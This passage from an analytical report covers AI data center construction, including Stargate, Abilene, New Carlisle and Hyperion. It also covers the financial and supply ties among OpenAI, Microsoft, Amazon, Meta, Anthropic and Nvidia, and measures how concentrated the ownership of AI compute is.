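Meta also has many smaller sites. Six of them, including those in Temple, Texas, and Aiken, South Carolina, together have roughly a million H100e, more than Prometheus has. This total assumes that the sites Epoch AI expected to open in June did open.

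### OpenAI and Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, at the White House in January 2025. He called it a "resounding declaration of confidence in America's potential", WTOP reported. Crews had already been working for eight months in Abilene, the only Stargate site in the United States known to be running today.

In July 2025, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the Stargate joint venture had not yet signed any contracts and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. Stargate has since become a collective name for sites that OpenAI uses, which have different developers and chip owners.

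In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites: two in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Ohio and the Midwest. They said Stargate now had 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over the next three years. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) attributed 5.5 gigawatts to Abilene alone, more than four times what its eight buildings need. The Midwestern site is in Wisconsin, and the companies later added one in Michigan.

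In April 2026, Epoch AI found construction or land clearing at all seven sites:

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned facility power | Construction began | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | spring 2024 | summer 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | summer 2025 | late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle | 2.2 GW | late 2025 | late 2028 |
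| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | summer 2025 | late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | early 2026 | late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | late 2025 | late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW | late 2025 | unknown |

The Stargate sites add up to more than 9 gigawatts. In April, Epoch AI estimated that 0.6 gigawatts of this was already running, in four buildings at Abilene. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts was operational there, in two buildings. Epoch AI has since moved the opening of the third and fourth buildings to May. Its April estimate was therefore about twice the true figure, even though Abilene is the Stargate site with the best evidence.

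Epoch AI's estimate for the last two buildings is also an inference. In March, the eighth building looked roughly as the third had the previous September, about seven months before the third opened. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the eighth would open at the start of November. Its revised date for the third building makes the gap eight months, which would put the eighth's opening in late November.

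The other sites are much further behind. Shackelford County had no computing power in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Vantage expected to hand over the first building in late 2026, but the tenant must then install the chips, and Epoch AI estimated in June that the first computing power would come online in January 2027. The largest of these sites is expected to be in New Mexico, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* forecasts 5.1 million H100e by the end of 2028, five times Abilene's current capacity.

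OpenAI may miss some of these dates. After voters in the November 2026 midterm elections turned against data centers in several states, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that some projects might be delayed (The Business Times, *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the same week that the expansion would go ahead (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*).

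### The expansion that OpenAI dropped

On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a plan to add about 600 megawatts at Abilene, which would have brought the campus to around 2 gigawatts. The decision did not affect the eight buildings already under construction.

Reporters gave several explanations. Bloomberg cited failed negotiations over financing and changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its own demand. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reports that a winter storm had also damaged OpenAI's relationship with Crusoe by knocking out liquid-cooling equipment and taking several buildings offline for days. The Information reported that the "real reason" was power, which would not be ready at the expansion site for about a year. By then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and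 OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* argues that paying for Blackwell chips that would be a generation old when the buildings opened made no commercial sense for OpenAI.

Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had considered expanding the Abilene site but had decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

Oracle responded more forcefully, calling the reports "false and incorrect" on March 9. It said that two buildings were fully operational, that it was working "in lockstep" with Crusoe and that it had completed the leasing for its wider agreement to supply OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts. It did not say whether the expansion was still going ahead. A Bloomberg reporter replied that the companies had dropped the expansion lease but that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track, so both sides' specific claims could be true. At the time, shareholders were suing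 Oracle over its disclosures about the buildout, which Tom's Hardware suggested might explain the tone. A LinkedIn post that seemed to be an insider's confirmation of Bloomberg's story was probably fake.

Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the plot and tried to interest Meta in it, according to Bloomberg, because Nvidia wanted to keep out its rival AMD's chips. Later in March, Crusoe announced that Microsoft, formerly OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, would take two new buildings there, next to OpenAI's eight, along with a 900-megawatt power plant. The combined campus will total 2.1 gigawatts.

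Microsoft was willing to pay for the site within weeks, so late power and an older generation of chips cannot have made it worthless. Microsoft could also choose newer chips. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's two buildings to hold about 1.5 million H100e by November 2027, 50% more than OpenAI's eight. The delay in power seems to have been the most important factor, because it made the choice of chips a problem and because Microsoft's deal came with a power plant. Financing may have mattered for this lease, but OpenAI and Oracle were completing much larger leases elsewhere at the same time, so a general shortage of money is a poor explanation.

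### Announced capacity and working capacity

OpenAI's largest commitment came five months later, in August 2026, when it signed the lease with SB Energy for the southern Ohio campus, on the site of a former uranium processing plant. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it as a 10-gigawatt campus. OpenAI said that at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure would support the site, which measures power supply, so the IT power could be considerably lower. The first 800 megawatts of computing capacity should open in 2028, and OpenAI expects construction to continue until 2032.

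The contract allows for OpenAI's possible departure. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts and has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the site.

The next table compares the capacity companies have announced with the capacity running at the end of November, both in facility power. The figures for running capacity are Epoch AI's IT power multiplied by its standard overheads.

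| Project | Announced | Working | Share working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1 GW | 0.8 GW | about 80% |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 2.2 GW | 1.2 GW | about 55% |
| Stargate's seven US sites | more than 9 GW | 1.15 GW | about 12% |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 5 GW | 0 | 0% |
| Southern Ohio (OpenAI) | 10 GW | 0 | 0% |
| Total | about 27 GW | about 3.2 GW | about 12% |

The Stargate row assumes that none of the six later sites has opened since the summer. The share is even smaller when measured in dollars, since Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion, about 6 percent of the $500 billion Trump announced.

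OpenAI has more compute than these rows show, because it also runs models on Microsoft's chips. It probably uses part of both Fairwater sites, and Epoch AI lists it as the only user of another Microsoft site, Project Osmium, which has about 150,000 H100e.

Most of these sites are not due until 2028 or later, so a low share does not mean that a project is failing. Once buildings are standing, forecasts have been accurate to within a few months. Crusoe's eight buildings at Abilene were due by the middle of 2026 on one schedule and by the end of the year on another, and they seem to have opened in between. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. It has 1.475 million.

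When crews have only cleared the land, the design can still change, as it did in Wisconsin. Before that, a company can abandon the project, as OpenAI did with an unsigned expansion lease. Governments that plan power lines or tax revenue around announced gigawatts should therefore check which buildings have roofs and a confirmed electricity supply.

### Why equal power does not mean equal compute

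New Carlisle has 26 percent more IT power than Abilene but 20 percent less compute:

| | Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 824 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Compute | 1,019,000 H100e | 818,000 H100e |
| H100e per megawatt | 1,240 | 790 |

The difference comes from the chips. Each Nvidia GPU at Abilene provides about 2.5 H100e and needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power. Based on figures for New Carlisle's first seven buildings, each Trainium2 provides about 0.6 H100e and needs about 0.8 kilowatts. Amazon therefore uses over 50% more power for the same rated speed.

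This does not show that Amazon made a bad choice, because Amazon designs Trainium itself and does not pay Nvidia's prices, and H100e measures only peak speed. Epoch AI's cost estimates do not settle the question either. They imply about $31,000 per H100e at Abilene and $48,000 at New Carlisle, but Epoch AI applies the same cost per gigawatt to every site, whatever chips it contains, so the difference reflects only power efficiency.

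Newer chips will change the comparison. Amazon's 14 planned buildings at New Carlisle should deliver about 1,050 H100e per megawatt because they will use Trainium3 chips. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to reach about 2,500, twice the figure for Abilene. A megawatt that opens in 2028 may therefore provide two or three times as much compute as one running in 2026, so plans stated in gigawatts understate how much compute the companies intend to add.

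### How fast sites go up

Epoch AI measures construction time from when crews visibly begin clearing land to the first sign that a building is running. Without direct evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished. Abilene and New Carlisle both took about 16 months. Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites took 30 and 33 months, and Meta's Prometheus took 42. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but the Microsoft and Meta sites took longer.

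The longer build times are partly misleading. Crews began clearing land for the first Prometheus buildings in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so Meta was probably planning an ordinary data center. Colossus 2 took only eight months, but SpaceXAI started with an existing building.

Once the first building is running, the rest can follow quickly. New Carlisle went from its first buildings to a gigawatt of facility power in about nine months, and Abilene did it in about 13.

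The compute of the largest AI data center has grown even faster, doubling every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) between August 2024 and June 2026, according to a trend line Epoch AI fitted to ten successive records. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Chips at the leading sites have therefore delivered about 40 percent more compute per megawatt each year, and the rest of the growth has come from using more electricity.

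The seven-month figure is approximate. When Epoch AI reran the analysis 1,000 times with random errors in the data, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. The analysis also attributed two of the records to Prometheus, which Epoch AI credited with 760,000 H100e in May 2026. After the drone footage, Epoch AI cut its estimate for that month to 419,000, so Prometheus never held the record. The trend looks much the same without Prometheus. Colossus 1, the SpaceXAI site that Anthropic now leases, led with 100,000 H100e in September 2024. Colossus 2 has nearly 15 times as much 27 months later, again a doubling every seven months.

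In June, Epoch AI forecast that no site would have meaningfully more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and then Hyperion would return the largest site's compute to its trend. In October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the forecast for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million. On trend, the largest site would have about 5 million H100e by January 2028. Hyperion, at 4.1 million, would be below the trend but within its margin of error, provided Meta opens it on time.

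## How do the four compete while depending on one another?

OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compete for the same customers, chips and building sites, but Microsoft and Amazon are also OpenAI's suppliers and investors. Microsoft owns about 24 percent of OpenAI. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and also backs its rival Anthropic. Meta buys cloud services from Amazon but has no known stake in any of the other three.

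### What they compete for

All four make AI products. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and a coding tool, Codex. Microsoft's Copilot assistants use OpenAI's models, and Microsoft is developing models of its own. Meta has Muse Spark and Amazon has the Nova family.

Microsoft and Amazon also sell other companies' models. A business can use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through Microsoft's Foundry or Amazon's Bedrock, next to the data it already keeps in that cloud. In April 2026, Microsoft told investors that over 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, and that the number using both OpenAI and Anthropic models had doubled in a quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable leading models to coexist within two or three years, with most companies using several, according to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. A cloud company can therefore profit whichever developer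 has the best model, as long as customers run it on that company's servers. This helps explain why Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies compete just as intensely for supplies. Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.3 million a year, and that customers took the capacity almost immediately. Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* reports that in July he had said even $220 billion of spending would not meet the year's demand, and had given the cost of memory chips as the main reason for raising the forecast. Every large order for memory leaves less for the other buyers.

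Sites with a power supply are scarce too. When OpenAI gave up the extra plot at Abilene, Nvidia offered it to Meta, but Microsoft took it. The companies also need many of the same electricians and construction crews.

### How Microsoft's exclusive rights ended

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was a small research laboratory. In return, Microsoft got the exclusive right to host OpenAI's systems and provide its technology to businesses. OpenAI later needed more compute than Microsoft could supply, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The two companies then loosened the agreement in three steps.

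The first came on January 21, 2025, the day Trump announced Stargate. Microsoft (2025) exchanged its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that this cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle. Microsoft was a technology partner in Stargate but, unlike Oracle, did not put equity into it, according to Data Center Dynamics.

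In October 2025, Microsoft also gave up the right of first refusal. OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft (2025) valued its roughly 27 percent stake in OpenAI at $135 billion. Azure remained the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. That exclusivity would last until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

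Four months later, OpenAI and Amazon announced a product for Bedrock that used OpenAI's models. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the terms now in force:

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Microsoft has first refusal | OpenAI can choose any supplier | OpenAI can choose any supplier |
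| OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | any cloud |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models | through 2030 | through 2032, exclusive until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
| Share of revenue OpenAI pays Microsoft | through 2030 | until a panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a cap |

In return for giving up its exclusivity, Microsoft will keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, unless the payments first reach an undisclosed cap. Before April, the payments would have stopped once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to TagTeam's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. Microsoft has also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales, and OpenAI's products still ship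 first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

Customers saw the effect within months. By October, Amazon was selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, in direct competition with Azure.

### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11 percent of its $92.3 billion total. The figure comes from its October 28 regulatory filing, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI had contributed $24.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June, an average of $6 billion a quarter.

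Microsoft does not say how much of this is revenue share and how much is rent for computing capacity. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI's revenue is running at more than $40 billion a year, or about $10 billion a quarter. At 20 percent, the revenue share would be about $2 billion, and the other $8 billion would pay for computing and related services. If all of that $8 billion went through Azure, OpenAI would account for about a quarter of Azure's revenue.

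These estimates also imply that Microsoft bills OpenAI roughly as much as OpenAI earns from its customers. OpenAI would then need investors' money to pay Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and its own staff. Its revenue figures come from press reports, so the comparison is rough, but even a large error would leave little revenue for the other suppliers.

OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. The debt equals about two months of bills, which is ordinary credit between businesses.

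Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI much more than the whole company does. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI provided about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI sales in the last fiscal year (The Business Times, *OpenAI accounted for likely 70% of Microsoft’s AI sales, disclosures show*). In January 2026, about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, or about $280 billion, was linked to OpenAI (Storyboard18, *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*). At its present pace, OpenAI would take more than seven years to earn that much revenue.

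Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from 27 percent in October 2025 to 25 percent the following June and 24 percent in September. The stake would shrink if OpenAI sold new shares to other investors, but Microsoft gave no reason for the latest fall.

### Amazon's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon is both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it. OpenAI already had a $38 billion contract with AWS, and in February it added $100 billion over eight years (OpenAI, 2026). It will use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027. Amazon invested $15 billion at the outset and will add $35 billion if OpenAI meets certain conditions. The deadline is December 31, 2028, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*. AWS also became the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents.

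Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is older, and its terms are easier to check because Anthropic filed to go public in October. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may invest up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to correct the breach. Anthropic still describes AWS as its main cloud and training provider.

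| Customer | Supplier | Agreed purchases | Period | Supplier's investment in the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion on top of earlier commitments | not published | $13 billion committed, 24% stake |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion | $100 billion of it over 8 years | $15 billion, plus $35 billion with conditions |
| OpenAI | Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts | not published | none known, but Oracle helps to fund Stargate |
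| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | $18 billion, plus up to $15 billion |
| Anthropic | Google | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | $23 billion, plus $20 billion with conditions |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | $5 billion |

OpenAI has also agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, according to its law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell.

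A contract's maximum value can be much larger than the amount the parties have committed to. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, more than the minimum in its Amazon contract. But either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so the firm part of the contract is a small fraction of the total.

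The cloud companies also control much of Anthropic's access to customers. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favor their own models.

### Why Meta is in a different position

If Amazon or Microsoft builds too much capacity, it can try to rent the surplus to cloud customers. Meta has no large cloud business, so it has to recover the cost of its data centers mainly through advertising and its own AI products. Meta's capital spending in the third quarter was 54 percent of its revenue, compared with 49 percent at Microsoft.

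Meta already rents extra compute from several cloud companies, and it may start selling some too. In July, The Straits Times reported that Meta was considering selling spare capacity, either by charging developers to use models on its servers or by renting out the computing power itself. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told shareholders in May that outside companies were asking for such services almost every week. Meta's October results did not report any cloud revenue, so it is still mainly a buyer.

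The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* argues that if Meta has spare capacity, its own models did not justify buying so much hardware. Timing could also explain the spare capacity. Rented capacity can meet an immediate need, while a new site such as Hyperion adds more than a gigawatt at once, and Meta may not need all of it at first.

Investors liked the plan, and Meta's shares rose 8.8 percent on the day of the report. Their response to Meta's October results is harder to interpret. The shares first rose by as much as 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). They fell more than 7 percent the next day, after Meta reported its first negative free cash flow since it went public in 2012, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026). AI spending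 was only one of several reasons to sell. An $18 billion legal settlement had also cut Meta's profit, and the company plans to sell non-voting shares, which would raise cash without weakening Zuckerberg's control but would dilute existing shareholders.

Alphabet has a cloud business, but its shares fell even further a week later. The record price of insurance against Meta's default and the July jump in Meta's shares on the prospect of a cloud business are better evidence that investors are harder on Meta.

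### What custom chips change

A company that can use only Nvidia's chips has little choice when Nvidia sets a price or decides who gets the first deliveries. Designing its own chip gives it an alternative, even if it keeps buying from Nvidia.

Amazon has the strongest alternative to Nvidia's chips of the four. It received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to spring 2026, over half of them Trainium, according to Amazon (2026). Measured by computing speed, Trainium's share is much smaller, about a fifth if the Trainium chips were all Trainium2 and the rest were Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Amazon also ordered more than a million Nvidia GPUs, to arrive from 2026.

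Amazon is also making it easier for customers to switch chips. Its TorchNeuron software lets Trainium chips run programs written in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework. Jassy plans to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027, which would put Amazon in direct competition with Nvidia in selling chips. Anthropic, which is to use up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium, also runs its models on chips from Google, Nvidia and AMD. A customer that can move its work between chips can bargain with all four suppliers.

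Microsoft's Maia chips and Meta's MTIA chips give the two companies less leverage over Nvidia for now. Their working Fairwater and Prometheus sites run on Nvidia GPUs, which makes a threat to switch suppliers less credible.

Custom chips also have drawbacks. Trainium2 needs more power than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs for the same rated speed, so a cheaper chip may be the worse buy where electricity is the limit. Amazon still faces the memory shortage too, since AI chips of every brand need memory.

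A buyer can also come to rely on a different supplier. Anthropic's largest contract, about $161.2 billion over five-year leases, is with the chipmaker Broadcom for equipment based on Google's TPUs.

Nvidia has used its money to keep customers. It agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI in the same funding round as Amazon, guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease in southern Ohio, and paid a deposit to keep AMD's chips out of the extra plot at Abilene. Nvidia and its large customers do not publish the prices they negotiate, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Trainium has also made GPUs cheaper.

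### Is the money circular?

Critics call these arrangements circular because companies give money to AI developers and get it back as revenue. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on that company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and recovers its cash, minus the cost of the servers. In effect, it has paid for its shares in the developer with compute. This is a good investment if the developer succeeds, but if it fails, the revenue will not have been a sign of real demand.

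Defenders of these deals can reply that suppliers often finance their customers, and that the deals pay for real servers that people use. The deals have also made OpenAI less dependent on any one company. In 2024 it needed Microsoft's permission to use another supplier, but it now has large contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has fallen as the number of suppliers has grown.

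One test is to compare what each supplier has invested with what the customer pays it.

| Supplier and customer | Supplier's investment | Customer's payments | Investment as a share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $11.7 billion by the end of 2025 | $34.1 billion, July 2025 to September 2026 | 34% at most |
| Amazon and OpenAI | up to $50 billion | $138 billion promised | 36% |
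| Amazon and Anthropic | up to $33 billion | at least $110 billion promised | 30% |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | $5 billion | at least $44.9 billion promised | 11% |

Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of a $13 billion commitment, according to Game Industry Library (2026). OpenAI had spent much of that money before July 2025, so the true share for Microsoft is lower than 34 percent. In all four cases, most of the money has to come from other sources.

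The test makes Amazon's deal with OpenAI look better than it should because the two companies pay on different schedules. OpenAI's purchases from Amazon would average about $17 billion a year over eight years, while Amazon may invest its full $50 billion by the end of 2028. Amazon's investment could therefore cover nearly three years of those purchases.

Looking at one pair of companies at a time also misses money that passes from one supplier to another. OpenAI can use Nvidia's investment to pay Microsoft, for example, and Microsoft can use that revenue to buy Nvidia's chips. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026. All three supply its data centers or chips and profit when it builds more, so their share of the round is strong support for the critics.

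Anthropic is a weaker example of circular money because its customers paid enough to cover its compute costs. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute. The risk is in its purchase commitments. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year after delivery. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter, and growth of about 45 percent in the third quarter would bring that to roughly $67 billion, still well short of the cost of those deals.

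Rising valuations create another circular dependence. The first $8 billion Amazon invested in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper by April, according to Fortune (2026), and later gains made up most of Amazon's second-quarter profit. Anthropic's value depends partly on its fast growth, which it could not sustain without the computing capacity it rents from Amazon and others.

Not all four companies depend on OpenAI's revenue. Meta has no known contract that depends on it. Amazon has $15 billion at stake in OpenAI so far, but OpenAI will not start using its 2 gigawatts of Trainium until 2027. Microsoft made a net profit of $36.6 billion in the quarter in which OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue, so it would remain very profitable without OpenAI. Oracle has the most to lose because of its debts and negative cash flow.

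The damage would also depend on why OpenAI ran out of money. If it lost customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more compute, and Microsoft and Oracle could rent them OpenAI's servers. If businesses decided AI was worth less than they had expected, Anthropic would struggle too. Amazon and Microsoft would then have idle servers as well as falling investments, and owning shares in both developers would protect them very little.

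OpenAI expects negative free cash flow of nearly $280 billion between 2026 and 2030, SmartAsset reports, so it will have to keep raising money for years. In June 2026 it filed confidentially to go public, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a listing is unlikely before 2027. Until OpenAI publishes that filing, outsiders will not know how much of its promised spending it could cancel.

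## How concentrated is AI compute, and does competition law reach it?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no compute and rent most of what they use from these five companies. Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have studied the cloud companies' position. American judges have dismissed antitrust claims against Microsoft and Amazon before hearing any evidence.

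### Who owns the chips

The five companies' holdings come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which used Epoch AI's data. Microsoft has "just under" 3.5 million H100e and Oracle "just over" 1 million, so those two rows are approximate. Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave and SpaceXAI separately. The shares assume a world total of 20 million H100e, roughly what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

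| Owner | Compute, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17.0% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.1 | 5.5% | 30 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 4.35 | 21.8% | 0 to 92 |
| Total | 20 | 100% | about 1,250 to 1,350 |

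Google leads because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of Google's H100 equivalents (H100e) to TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Without them, Google would own about as much AI compute as Oracle. The "Everyone else" category includes all Chinese companies, which together hold just over 5 percent.

Data center ownership in general is less concentrated. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, found that all hyperscale operators combined hold 48 percent of the world's data center capacity, Network World reports. Synergy expects them to hold 67 percent by 2031, as companies keep moving out of their own server rooms.

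### How good the ownership figures are

Cloud companies do not publish how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each chipmaker sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. It attributes all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, the companies that designed them.

Nvidia's chips are harder to divide among buyers because Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, but does not disclose each customer's share. Financial analysts' estimates of those shares for 2024 average about 21 percent for Microsoft, 11 percent for Meta, and 8 percent each for Amazon and Google. Epoch AI checks these estimates against the companies' capital spending. It raised Meta's share to about 13 percent for 2025 because, at 11 percent, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking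 portion of Meta's capital spending while Meta was rapidly building AI data centers.

It also corrects for discounts, because hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less per server than smaller cloud companies. If they make up half of sales and get 10 percent off, the average buyer pays 95 percent of the full price and a hyperscaler pays 90 percent. A hyperscaler therefore gets about 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer.

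The split for 2025 is the weakest point because most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025. An error in that split also matters more than an error in the earlier years, because Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Oracle's figure is the least reliable of the five, since only one research firm had estimated its purchases for 2024.

Some of the compute may also be in the wrong place or not yet running. Chipmakers often record a sale when a chip reaches the company that assembles the server, which can be months before the server starts running. Nvidia chips totalling between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e probably reached China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI assumes these came through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies rather than from the hyperscalers' orders. Epoch AI also leaves out Microsoft's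 and Meta's own chips, which they make in much smaller numbers.

An earlier Epoch AI release put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. Both releases show the share rising by several points in under two years, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figure of 71 percent.

### A concentration index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for a market of ten equal firms. US antitrust agencies consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

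The seven owners in the table add up to 1,253 points. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so the remaining owners should all be smaller. They would add 92 points if there were about five, each nearly as large as CoreWeave, and almost nothing if there were dozens. Ownership of the world's AI compute is therefore moderately concentrated, at roughly 1,250 to 1,350 points. The uncertainty about Google's TPUs changes the result by less than 100 points either way.

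A competition authority would probably define the market differently, though, because a market consists of products a customer could switch between. A startup that needs GPUs cannot rent Meta's, and Google uses only about half of its AI compute for its cloud business. A rough index for rented compute would count half of Google's chips, none of Meta's or SpaceXAI's, and all of those owned by Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave.

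The answer then depends on the smaller "neoclouds", firms that specialize in renting out AI chips. About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, or 3.3 million H100e, belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not break down. The index for rented compute is about 1,400 if neoclouds own all of it, 1,800 if they own half, and 2,400 if they own none. The industry could therefore look moderately or highly concentrated, depending on a share that outsiders don't know. Microsoft and Amazon also keep some of their chips for their own products, so these figures are approximate.

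The index also treats Microsoft and Amazon as independent rivals, although both have invested in OpenAI and in Anthropic. It covers only one layer of the industry, the ownership of chips. Nvidia designed more than 13 million of the 20 million H100e, so Nvidia and Google alone would contribute about 4,600 points to an index for chip designers. By this measure, chip design is far more concentrated than chip ownership.

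### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five leading AI developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column of the table compares each estimate with 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's reference figure for the chips that were running.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
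|---|---|---|---|
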